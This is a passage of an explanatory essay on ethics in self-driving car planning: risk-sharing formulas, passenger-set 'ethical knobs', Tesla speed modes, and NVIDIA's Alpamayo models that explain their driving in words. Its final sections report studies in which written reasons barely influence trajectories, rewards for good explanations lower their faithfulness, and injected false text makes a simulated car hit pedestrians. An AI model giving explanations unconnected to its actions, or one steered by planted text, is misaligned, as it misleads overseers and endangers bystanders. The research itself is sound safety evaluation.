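Geisslinger and colleagues took this term from Rawls. It depends only on harm, not on how probable the collision is. Harms are usually much larger numbers than risks, so an exponent γ of at least 1 shrinks the result.

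responsibility term = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ

The value r, which ranges from 0 to just under 1, represents how responsible a person is for the danger. The planner works out where each road user could legally and physically go. Someone who could only be hit outside that area, such as a cyclist who runs a red light, gets a higher r. So does a driver who would rear-end the car in front. Every motor vehicle gets at least a small r because its mass brings danger into traffic.

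The combined score subtracts the responsibility term:

risk score = w₁ × total risk + w₂ × equality + w₃ × worst-off − (w₁ ÷ n) × responsibility

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each idea matters. The subtraction means that a person with an r of 0.5 counts half as much as anyone else in the total-risk term.

Suppose the car is passing between a cyclist and a concrete barrier. Trajectory A keeps away from the barrier, and trajectory B keeps away from the cyclist. Using invented figures, hitting the cyclist would cause the cyclist a harm of 0.6, and hitting the barrier would cause the passenger a harm of 0.4.

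| | A: close to the cyclist | B: close to the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Total-risk term | 0.0065 | 0.0055 |
| Equality term | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Largest harm to anyone | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A selfish planner picks A because it minimises only the passenger's risk. Total risk and equality both favour B. The worst-off term is the same for both trajectories because hitting the cyclist would be equally harmful on either, even though a collision is four times as likely on A. The car would have to slow down to lower this term.

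### Two thousand simulated drives

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios in towns, in the country and on motorways, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They gave the total-risk, equality and worst-off terms equal weights, only as an example. They compared their planner with a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk.

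Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the researchers compared the 100 highest. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but other people's risk was clearly lower under the ethical one, most of all for pedestrians and cyclists. These two groups still bore the highest risks, because a collision injures them more.

The simulated accidents mostly confirmed this, except that the ethical and selfish planners caused about the same total harm to people outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They also had to leave out the responsibility term, because the other road users in the simulation follow fixed paths and never react to the car, so some will drive into the back of it if it slows down.

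In a later thesis, Geisslinger repeated the test with weights from a survey: 53% for total risk, 35% for the worst-off and 12% for equality. Geisslinger also tested each term alone. The table shows the total harm from all accidents, where 1 unit equals one person suffering the greatest possible harm.

| Planner | Harm to the car's occupants | Harm to everyone else | Pedestrians' and cyclists' part of that | Total harm |
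|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical, with survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

With these weights, the ethical planner did less than half as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the selfish one, and slightly more to the car's occupants. But the reduction is about two units over 2,000 scenarios, so a few collisions could account for it.

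Most of the improvement over the standard planner came from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner nearly halved the total. Mixing the principles added very little. Compared with the mixture, a planner that only minimised total risk did slightly better for the car's occupants and for other road users as a whole, and only slightly worse for pedestrians and cyclists. The worst-off term was meant to protect whoever stood to lose most, but used on its own it led to more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner did.

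The maximum acceptable risk had a larger effect. When Geisslinger added a limit of 1 in 100,000 to the ethical planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. With a limit ten times stricter, it rose to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the simulation, in which other traffic doesn't respond to the car, so driving slowly or stopping can lead to a crash.

### Where the principles go wrong

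Geisslinger gives a counterexample to using each principle alone. Equality alone would choose certain, maximum harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them, because the two victims suffer equally. The worst-off term alone would choose certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance of harm 1.0 for each person, although the second option carries less total risk. Minimising total risk alone would expose one person to a 50% chance of maximum harm to spare another completely, even if the two could have shared a slightly larger total risk. The thesis concludes that the planner needs all the principles together.

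Adding the terms together rules out the most absurd choices, but a milder version of the equality problem remains. Suppose the car beside the barrier has a third trajectory, C, which leaves the passenger's risk at 0.008 and doubles the cyclist's from 0.003 to 0.006, without making anyone safer. The total-risk term rises by 0.0015, but the equality term falls by 0.003, so with the equal weights of the published test the planner ranks C above B. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. With the survey weights, which count equality for much less, the planner ranks B above C.

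In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), Goodall suggests making the value of a life rise steeply as death becomes more likely. That could protect people from very high risks without this side effect. A simple version would square each person's risk before adding the results. The cyclist's 0.012 on trajectory A would then weigh heavily, so B would still beat A. But B would also beat C, since raising anyone's risk always makes the sum larger.

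The responsibility term is the hardest to defend. Geisslinger and colleagues hope it will discourage people from stepping in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop. Suppose the cyclist is a nine-year-old who has ridden through a red light, and the planner sets r at 0.6. With the survey weights, the car now chooses A over B, which quadruples the child's risk. The term will not have deterred a child that young, and most people would want the car to take more care around a child. The planner cannot make an exception because it excludes age by design, as the German rules require.

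The researchers concede that their software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. They keep r below 1 so that endangering a rule-breaker is never a goal in itself for the planner. However, the equality term can defeat that safeguard. With the child's r at 0.6 and the survey weights, C scores better than B, so the car would double the child's risk without benefiting anyone. A company could avoid this by keeping r small, but Geisslinger leaves the values of r to future research.

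*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) is a reply to the Munich researchers, published in the same journal. According to the summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), it objects that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. Rawls, for instance, was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not single manoeuvres. The conflict between principles is less damaging, because the Munich researchers combined them so that each would restrain the others. But whenever the principles conflict, the weights decide the outcome.

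### Who should set the weights

The Munich researchers wanted society to choose the weights, so they built an online survey to find out how it might do so. Each of nine questions described two people and two ways of dividing risk between them. In one, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second unharmed. Option B gives the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0. Total risk is 0.48 either way. Someone who picks B over A cares more about equality than about avoiding the worst harm.

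Participants did not know which of the two people they would be, an idea that also comes from Rawls. The survey asked about risks instead of certain deaths and gave no one's age or status, so its questions are much closer than the Moral Machine's to the decisions a planner has to make.

Geisslinger had 247 participants after removing people who had clicked through too fast. About 80% were men, and most were German. For about 80% of participants, some set of weights matched all nine answers, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. The three principles therefore describe these people's choices fairly well, although the questions gave them little chance to express any other principle. Participants disagreed widely about the weights. Geisslinger used the average and admits that this is a compromise, not a consensus. People may also not want to divide the tiny risks of an ordinary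 drive in the same way as a 20% or 80% chance of injury.

Kirchmair and Paulo have since written a book about dilemmas and self-driving cars. Hölzer (2025), reviewing it in *Enter Technico*, quotes their view that "we the people have to decide" and calls it hard to swallow. The alternative is that a manufacturer decides, but Goodall objects that shifting risk from one person to another without anyone's consent may be legal but seems unfair. He draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who asks whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, know about it and had any say in it, and whether the decision-maker profits from it. A cyclist beside a robotaxi gets little or nothing from the trip and has no say in how the car divides the danger, while the company that decides earns the fare.

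Publishing the weights would help the cyclist to object, and this is the planner's best claim to explicability. After a crash, an investigator could recalculate every term and find out which one decided the choice. But the risks in the formula come from a neural network whose workings nobody can interpret, so the investigator might still not know why the cyclist's estimated risk was low. Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same network and found that it often made physically impossible predictions with too much confidence. When a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit, they replaced it with a simple calculation. Geisslinger also found that the network can place road users outside the drivable area, which makes collisions seem less likely than they are.

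A company also needs to explain why it chose its weights. It could say that equality counts for 12% because 247 people's answers averaged out that way, and the public could at least dispute that reason. But the company would still have to justify applying the figure to people who never took part.

### Risk as other people see it

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates everybody's risk from the car's point of view. Suppose an automated car overtakes through a slower car's blind spot and moves back in ahead of it. The automated car has tracked the slower car throughout and rates the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver has not seen it coming and could not have predicted it.

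Their claim that the Munich planner accounts for none of these differences between road users goes too far, because its harm model calculates each side's injuries separately. But the planner has no estimate of how uncertain other people are about what the car will do next.

Their own planner, published in February 2026, adds one. It can minimise the car's risk (egoistic), other people's risk as seen from their side (altruistic), or the average of the two:

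collective risk cost = (egoistic risk cost + altruistic risk cost) ÷ 2

The researchers tested all three versions in 683 simulated scenarios, 547 at T-junctions and the rest in merging scenes or on an American motorway. In one left turn, the egoistic car pulled out ahead of the approaching traffic, while the collective one stopped and let a vehicle pass. In a merging scene, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements, and otherwise slowed down and waited for a larger gap.

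Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8% to 22% and raised the car's own by 7% to 9%. These percentages have different baselines, so they do not by themselves show that the exchange was worthwhile. However, the collective version's overall risk cost was no higher than the egoistic version's. The altruistic version did worst overall because the car took on a lot of danger without making other people consistently much safer.

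The collective cost adds up everyone's risk and has no term for equality, the worst-off or responsibility, so it is close to the total-risk planner that did so well in Geisslinger's test. Both results suggest that most of the benefit comes from counting other people's risk at all, and that which theory of fairness is used matters less than the philosophical debate implies.

The 2026 study also has weaknesses. There are hardly any good models yet of how other drivers perceive an automated car, so the researchers set that uncertainty by hand as low, moderate or high, and gave everyone in a scene the same level. The other vehicles again never reacted to the car. The main results measure risk as the planner itself calculated it, not injuries.

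### From simulation to the street

TUM (2023) announced that it would test the Munich planner in traffic on its research vehicle EDGAR, a converted Volkswagen van. Geisslinger's thesis, accepted by the university in April 2024, still listed these tests as future work.

Speed is one obstacle, because the planner has to produce a new trajectory every tenth of a second. On a single core of a laptop processor, the prototype needed about 2.7 milliseconds per trajectory, so checking 100 of them would take more than a quarter of a second. Predicting the movements of five road users took another 85 milliseconds. The four fairness terms accounted for about 0.1% of the extra computing time, and nearly all the rest was spent estimating who might collide and how badly they would be hurt. Geisslinger expects to make the planner fast enough by rewriting the code in a faster language and evaluating many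 trajectories at once.

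## Should the passenger choose? The "ethical knob"

If neither a company nor an average of survey answers should decide how a car distributes risk, the decision could go to the person riding in it. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) propose a dial with three settings for unavoidable crashes. On the altruistic setting, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. On the egoistic setting, it always protects its passengers, and on the impartial setting, it counts every life equally and minimises deaths. The manufacturer would only have to ensure that the car follows the chosen setting. Passengers could change the setting between trips, for instance when a child is on board.

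Since real crashes are uncertain, the three researchers also describe a dial that turns smoothly. The passenger's life gets a weight x between 0 and 1, other people's lives get 1 − x, and the car takes the option with the lower expected cost:

expected cost = weight of the life at risk × probability of death

Suppose the passenger sets x at 0.6. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. The weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is 70% instead, the weighted risk of going straight is only 0.28 and the car goes straight, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

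### The legal case

Contissa and colleagues argue that the law excuses some choices by a person in danger that it would not excuse if an engineer made them. They compare three crashes in which the car stays on course.

| Who could die | Human driver | Engineer who programmed the car | Passenger who set the dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians, or one passer-by if the car swerves | Justifiable, because the driver lets people die rather than killing someone | Doubtful, because the engineer chose the larger number of deaths | The dial has no effect, and the car should minimise deaths |
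| One pedestrian, or the person in the car | Necessity | Depends on whether the country excuses someone who is not in danger | Necessity may apply |
| Several pedestrians, or the person in the car | Necessity | Unjustifiable anywhere | Necessity may apply |

The defence of necessity would remove only criminal liability. The passenger might still have to compensate the victims, and insurers would presumably charge more for an egoistic setting.

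This argument is inconsistent about the timing of the choice. In the first crash, the passenger cannot claim merely to have let people die, because the passenger set the dial in advance. In the other two, the passenger can plead necessity, even though nobody was in danger when the passenger set the dial. Contissa and colleagues also say that the defence usually requires proportionality, and killing several people to save one hardly seems proportionate.

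### The moral proxy argument

The moral case for a dial comes largely from the philosopher Jason Millar, later the lead author of the Stanford workshop study. Millar argued in 2015 that a technology can be a moral proxy, carrying out a moral choice on somebody's behalf. Suppose a child falls in front of a car at the mouth of a narrow tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or steer into the wall and kill its passenger. A manufacturer that programs either response makes a life-or-death decision for the passenger without permission, much like a doctor who operates on a conscious patient without asking. Contissa and colleagues quote Millar's conclusion that designers should try to build in options "allowing the choice to be left to the user".

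The argument fits the European committee's idea of autonomy as the power to decide what to delegate. But a patient who refuses an operation mostly risks their own life, whereas a passenger who refuses to hit the wall risks the life of a child who has not authorised anyone to make that choice. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, similarly objects that nobody can presume a pedestrian has agreed to die so that a passenger can live.

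### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) accept that a personal setting respects autonomy, but argue that it would put everyone in more danger. They compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their paper, Pan (2022) gives an example with three people and two cars.

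Three people travel in two cars, one alone and two together, and each is equally likely to be the one alone. The cars reach a situation in which everyone in one car must die, and each car is equally likely to be the one that decides which. If both cars minimise harm, only the person riding alone dies. If both cars protect their own passengers, one person dies when the pair's car decides and two die when the other car decides, an average of 1.5 deaths.

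For Johanna, one of the three, the chance of dying in such a dilemma depends on her own setting and on everyone else's:

| | Others choose impartial | Others choose selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna chooses impartial | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| Johanna chooses selfish | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |

Johanna is safer with the selfish setting in either column. The other two face the same choice, so all three choose the selfish setting and end up with a risk of 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 3. Gogoll and Müller add that even people who start with an impartial setting will switch once they realise others are taking advantage of them. They therefore want the state to require one setting for every car, which Bracanović quotes as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

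### What the argument assumes

Everyone gains from cooperating only if each person sometimes travels alone and sometimes with others. Under the mandatory setting, someone who always drives alone would die in every one of these dilemmas, compared with half of them if everyone were selfish, while someone who always travels with a companion would never die. The mandatory setting is therefore not in everyone's interest, even in Gogoll and Müller's own example. If each car carries one person, one person dies whatever the settings, so there is nothing to gain from cooperating.

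Pedestrians and cyclists don't fit the model either, because they have no setting to give up in exchange for drivers' restraint. If they deserve protection from cars set to favor their passengers, the reason can't be a bargain with the drivers.

The table also leaves out money. Switching to the selfish setting saves Johanna in one of six dilemmas, and each time it kills two other people. If an insurer charged for those deaths at the value Johanna puts on her own life, the premium would be twice what the setting is worth to her, and a purely self-interested driver would reject the setting. Higher premiums could therefore achieve part of what a mandatory setting would, although the compensation courts award for a death may be too low to have this effect.

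It is also unclear how anyone would find out that others were taking advantage. These crashes are very rare, and nobody can see another car's setting from outside, so an impartial driver might never have a reason to switch.

A mandatory setting limits autonomy too. Bracanović quotes the German ethics commission's warning that a state that prescribed the correct choice would be acting "in a very paternalistic manner". Bracanović would rather give cars no rule for choosing between lives. But the car's ordinary driving software would then determine the outcome, as Hübner and White pointed out.

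### What people say they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) provides much of the evidence that people would choose selfishly. It reports six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in total. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, with 451 participants, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

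In the third survey, 259 people rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100, if they were riding with a family member. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In the fourth, 267 people divided 100 points among algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy.

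The last two surveys, with 376 and 393 participants, asked about making the sacrifice compulsory. Average support stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when the rule would save ten lives. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a mandatory setting could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the switch to safer cars. Gogoll and Müller's example can't show this effect because the same people ride in the same cars under either rule.

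Later research supports these findings only in part. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. In each country, the car that participants most often chose to buy was also the one that most of them wanted everyone to have. In Britain, 55% wanted all cars to save the most lives and 46% would buy one that did, while 23% preferred one that protected its occupants. In Japan, 55% wanted all cars to save pedestrians and 57% would buy such a car.

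These preferences changed when participants thought about their families. If a young relative would often be in the car, 57% in Britain and 40% in Japan chose to protect the occupants. If the relative would often be on foot, 50% in Britain and 74% in Japan chose to protect pedestrians. A passenger's setting might therefore depend on whom they happened to be thinking about.

Willingness to buy fell under every mandatory setting. In Britain, for example, it dropped from 5.1 to 4.1 on a seven-point scale when all cars had to save the most lives. Takaguchi and colleagues take this as support for a personal setting. However, they measured the starting figure before describing the possible settings, so some of the drop may come from people picturing the car killing someone. They also did not ask how likely people were to buy a car that offered a choice.

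People may also be less selfish about small risks than about certain death. In a representative survey in Germany, Krügel found that participants would accept some risk to themselves to benefit other road users. Celso de Melo and colleagues, in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, found that people programmed their vehicles to cooperate more than they would when driving themselves, because selfish short-term rewards are less prominent when people decide in advance. The experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). They were computerised and put nobody's life at stake, but most real trips don't put lives at stake either.

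### The settings drivers already have

The ethical knob remains a proposal, but Tesla owners can already choose how assertively their cars drive. In October 2025, Tesla introduced a profile called Mad Max, with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", according to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*.

A speed setting affects other people far more often than a crash dial would. Suppose a car travelling at 25 mph brakes hard and stops just short of a pedestrian. If it had braked equally hard from the same spot at 30 mph, it would have hit the pedestrian at almost 17 mph.

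Drivers reported on social media that cars in the new Mad Max mode could exceed speed limits. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) contacted Tesla for more information and said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle", according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Earlier that month, the agency had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas and was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations with the driver assistance system in use, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. That investigation began before Mad Max was released, so the reports are not evidence against that mode in particular.

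Tesla has also stopped letting drivers set a maximum speed for the system, which worries Magid (*Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*). Instead of setting a limit such as 65 mph, a driver who picks "Hurry" has to watch the car to find out how fast that is, and is still responsible for the speed. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* reports that some drivers stopped by police have tried to blame the software, and that police in Colorado released a video as a warning.

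In September 2026, a Belgian road-safety group reported on its own tests of Tesla's Full Self-Driving around Brussels. According to *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the system exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal.

NHTSA's 2025 answer doesn't work for a taxi with no human driver. On October 9, 2026, the agency began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists an estimated 1,000 vehicles and no crashes. The petitioner supplied three video links, and the agency had not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

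### What robotaxi riders want to control

For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people aged 19 to 29 who had used robotaxis in Chinese cities, and took 22 rides themselves. Many riders found the cars too cautious. They wanted to stop on the way to buy water or pick up a friend, to choose between routes, and to have separate driving modes for emergencies and relaxed trips. One hoped to tell the car aloud to hurry, or to drive smoothly for a pregnant passenger. None of the customisation requests the researchers describe was about whom the car should protect in a crash.

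The same rider wanted the car to bend traffic rules slightly in some situations as long as passengers were safe, a condition that leaves out everyone outside the car.

Other riders saw a danger in having more control. One thought it might be safer not to customise the speed, because a passenger who had raised it would be entirely responsible if the car then failed to react in time. Another feared being held responsible for a crash merely for ordering the ride. Deng and He describe a tension between passenger autonomy and accountability, and call on legal scholars to address it. Their interviewees were young, mostly well educated and already willing to use robotaxis, so older or more wary passengers may have different views.

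One rider also thought that a group should not take a robotaxi if any member objected. The ethical knob has a similar problem, because a family of four would have to share one setting.

### Liability for the setting

Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly chooses one version of a moral algorithm is to blame for the harm it does. Few passengers could choose knowingly, because a passenger who selects a fast mode doesn't know how often the car fails to detect a cyclist at dusk or how much longer it needs to stop. The company has the test results, so the tracing condition of meaningful human control points mainly to its staff. The company also decides which settings to offer. If passengers took on all liability by choosing a setting, the company could profit from selling a dangerous mode and leave its customers to pay for the damage.

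Contissa and colleagues would hold the manufacturer liable, along with the passenger, if the knob allowed an illegal choice. If a passenger set the weight of their own life at 0.95, for example, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose the passenger to a 10% chance of death. The researchers doubt that this would be lawful, but leave it to each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow.

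Passengers could reasonably pay for an informed choice within those limits, for example through a higher premium. But insurance only compensates bystanders after a crash. Since bystanders have no say in the setting, they also have a claim to a level of protection that no passenger can lower. One way to provide it is to separate the distance that keeps passengers comfortable from the distance that the duty of care requires, as the Ford and Stanford planner does. A fast mode could reduce the comfort distance, so that the car accelerated and braked more sharply, but it could not break the speed limit or pass a cyclist more closely than the duty of care allows. Passengers could still choose to accept more risk to protect people outside the car, though a parent would be making that choice for any child in the back seat.

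## A driving model that gives its reasons in words

A cyclist who thinks a car passed too close, or a passenger deciding whether to pick the faster mode, may want to know why the car drives as it does. Nobody can read the answer off an end-to-end model, so some developers have trained driving models to give written reasons for their actions. The chipmaker NVIDIA has published a well-documented family of such models called Alpamayo. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* describes it as NVIDIA's pitch for autonomy that is more interpretable than a black box.

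In a half-blocked lane, Alpamayo might generate the sentence "Moving left because a stopped truck blocks the right side", followed by a trajectory that goes left. The sentence explains the manoeuvre only if the sentence itself, or the truck it mentions, influenced the trajectory.

### From images to a sentence and a trajectory

Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and produces text and movement. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first version that gives reasons. A language model receives the camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes a short explanation. A second network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in about five steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one pair for each tenth of a second. Simple equations of motion then convert these pairs into a trajectory.

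According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert can draw at every layer on everything the language model has stored about the images, the car's motion and the sentence. The sentence can therefore influence the trajectory, but the images can also influence it directly, and the design does not force the car to do what the sentence describes.

Writing the explanation also takes time. On a powerful graphics processor, the model took 99 milliseconds per decision, including 70 to write the explanation. A car going 25 mph travels almost 80 centimetres in that 70 milliseconds.

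### Where the reasons come from

A model learns to write reasons from examples, and NVIDIA's researchers found many existing examples poor. Some gave vague advice to be cautious. Others cited sunny weather, or an event that had not happened yet, because the annotator had watched the whole video before writing. The researchers designed a stricter procedure:

1. Choose a video in which the driver makes a clear decision, and mark a moment about half a second before the car changes its behaviour.
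2. Show the annotator only the two seconds before that moment, and have them list whatever might matter, such as a pedestrian or a red light.
3. Show the next six seconds. The annotator picks at most one decision about speed and one about direction from a fixed list of 15, such as yielding or changing lanes.
4. Have the annotator write a reason that links the decision to things listed in step 2.

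The dataset contains 700,000 video segments. The researchers wanted people to produce or check about a tenth of the labels, and language models such as GPT-5 produced the rest by following similar steps. To check the automatic labels, they had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them. Its verdicts agreed with human reviewers' 92% of the time.

This procedure removes reasons that could not have influenced the driver, but it cannot recover the driver's actual reason, because the annotator has to infer from a video of the road why the driver braked. A model trained on such labels learns to write what a careful observer would have written. Its explanation may describe the street accurately and still have little to do with how the network produced its trajectory.

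### Rewarding agreement between words and action

After learning from these examples, the model sometimes produced a trajectory that didn't match what it wrote. At a stop sign, for instance, it wrote that the car would stop and then accelerate, but the trajectory it produced kept the car stopped. The researchers tried to correct this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to the same scene and training makes the ones that earn higher rewards more likely.

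One part of the reward is a grade from 0 to 5 that another AI model gives for how well the reason matches the annotator's. Another part rewards the trajectory for staying close to what the human driver did, avoiding collisions and being smooth. For the last part, a program translates the trajectory into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The model gets 1 if speed and direction both match and 0 otherwise.

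The researchers tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model.

| Training | Grade for the reason (0–5) | Agreement of words and action (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for the reason | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Rewards for the reason and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Rewards for the reason, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

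The second row shows the risk of judging these models by reading their output. When the researchers rewarded the model only for good explanations, the explanations improved but described the car's own behaviour less accurately. The agreement reward fixed this, but a model can earn the same score by changing the trajectory to fit the words or by changing the words to fit a trajectory it would have chosen anyway.

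The researchers compared a model trained to give reasons with one trained only on trajectories. In difficult recorded scenes, the best of the reasoning model's six predicted trajectories was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.99 metres for the other model. In 75 simulated scenes, the reasoning model left the road in 11%, compared with 17% for the other model. It had close encounters with other road users in 3% of scenes, compared with 4%, a difference well within the margin of error. The two models' scores for incidents that were their own fault were nearly the same. Giving reasons seems to have helped the car stay on the road, but these tests don't show that it made the car safer for other road users.

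### Newer versions and rival models

NVIDIA released the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super in August 2026. It scored 1.50 in the company's simulator, where a higher score means a longer distance between incidents. A version of Alpamayo 1.5 scored 1.37, but the error ranges overlap. On a test of reasoning about driving, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433, slightly above its predecessor's 0.414 and below the 0.502 of GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model. NVIDIA scored trajectories and reasons separately and reported no score for how well they agree.

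The newest model in the family, Alpamayo 2 Edge, is small enough to run in a car. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), it writes a reason only when needed, which saves computing power in routine driving. Most of the drive therefore has no written reasons. If the model misclassifies a dangerous scene as routine, an investigator may find no written reason for what the car did there.

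NVIDIA presents its open models as a contribution to more transparent self-driving cars. Anyone can download the weights (the learned numerical values) and experiment on them. But KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) points out that NVIDIA withheld Alpamayo 1's training recipe and 80,000 hours of driving data, so outsiders cannot trace a recurring fault to the training examples that caused it. KE:SAI also released a camera-only driving model with 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth of Alpamayo 1.5's size. It beat Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's simulator, so a good score there evidently doesn't require a large model that reasons in words.

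Waymo's research model EMMA writes a four-part rationale before its trajectory, as Nguyen, Guo and colleagues note in *VLADriveBench* (2026). Waymo's researchers reported that this step improved its planning by 6.7%. The British company Wayve started with a language model, LINGO-1 (2023), that commented on driving it did not control. LINGO-2 (2024) produces the commentary and the driving together, and a person can also give it instructions in words.

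### Does the written reason move the car?

One way to test whether a model's stated reason affects its driving is to change the reason and leave everything else alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They altered the reason a model had written, fed it back in, and measured how far the trajectory moved on average. In one kind of edit, a second language model rewrote the decision, so that "nudge left" became "nudge right". In others, they substituted a decision from an unrelated scene or deleted the text.

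Any change of wording can disturb a neural network slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of the edit = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

For comparison, they blanked the camera images. The table gives the results, in metres, for the three models they tested on NVIDIA's recordings of real drives.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
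|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | under 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

The output of AutoVLA, a model from another research group, changed more when its text was removed than when the text was wrong. Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to what its text meant, but even rewriting its decision moved the trajectory only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the model's reason changed the trajectory no more than paraphrasing it. A false reason could therefore move the car off its path, even though the true one added little to what the images already supplied.

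Manalu and colleagues also used image-editing software to erase the object the model had named, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new reasons no longer mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging because it shows that the causes were not made up. But the new trajectory did not always match the manoeuvre given in the new reason.

When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote, in unedited output, that it would move left or right, its trajectory ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as chance would predict. For Alpamayo-R1, the figure was 59 of 121. These figures probably overstate the problem because they are based only on where the trajectory ended. A car that moves left around a truck may be back in the middle of its lane six seconds later, and if the road bends right, the car will end up on the right.

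AutoVLA's driving matched its stated decision in 187 of 202 scenes on another dataset, even though changing that decision had little effect on the driving. Both apparently follow from the images, so they agree without one causing the other. Manalu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Song and colleagues that led to a similar suspicion. Song's group found that driving models trained without written reasoning could still plan well, and called such reasoning a by-product.

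Nguyen and colleagues, at Uber, judged Alpamayo 1.5 more favourably. They put it on an empty simulated street and replaced its reasons with text about a stopped car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, the car had travelled 20 metres less than it would have otherwise. They then placed an obstacle on the simulated road and told the model that the way was clear and it should accelerate. The car always stopped without this interference, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three out of four. When the obstacle was a car blocking the lane, the false text had no effect.

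ORION, a model that writes longer explanations, gave a very different result. One of its own reasons for braking shortened its predicted path by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres. Yet ORION's stated intentions matched its driving more often than Alpamayo's did. A developer who checked only for this agreement would have picked ORION, even though its driving did not depend on what its words meant.

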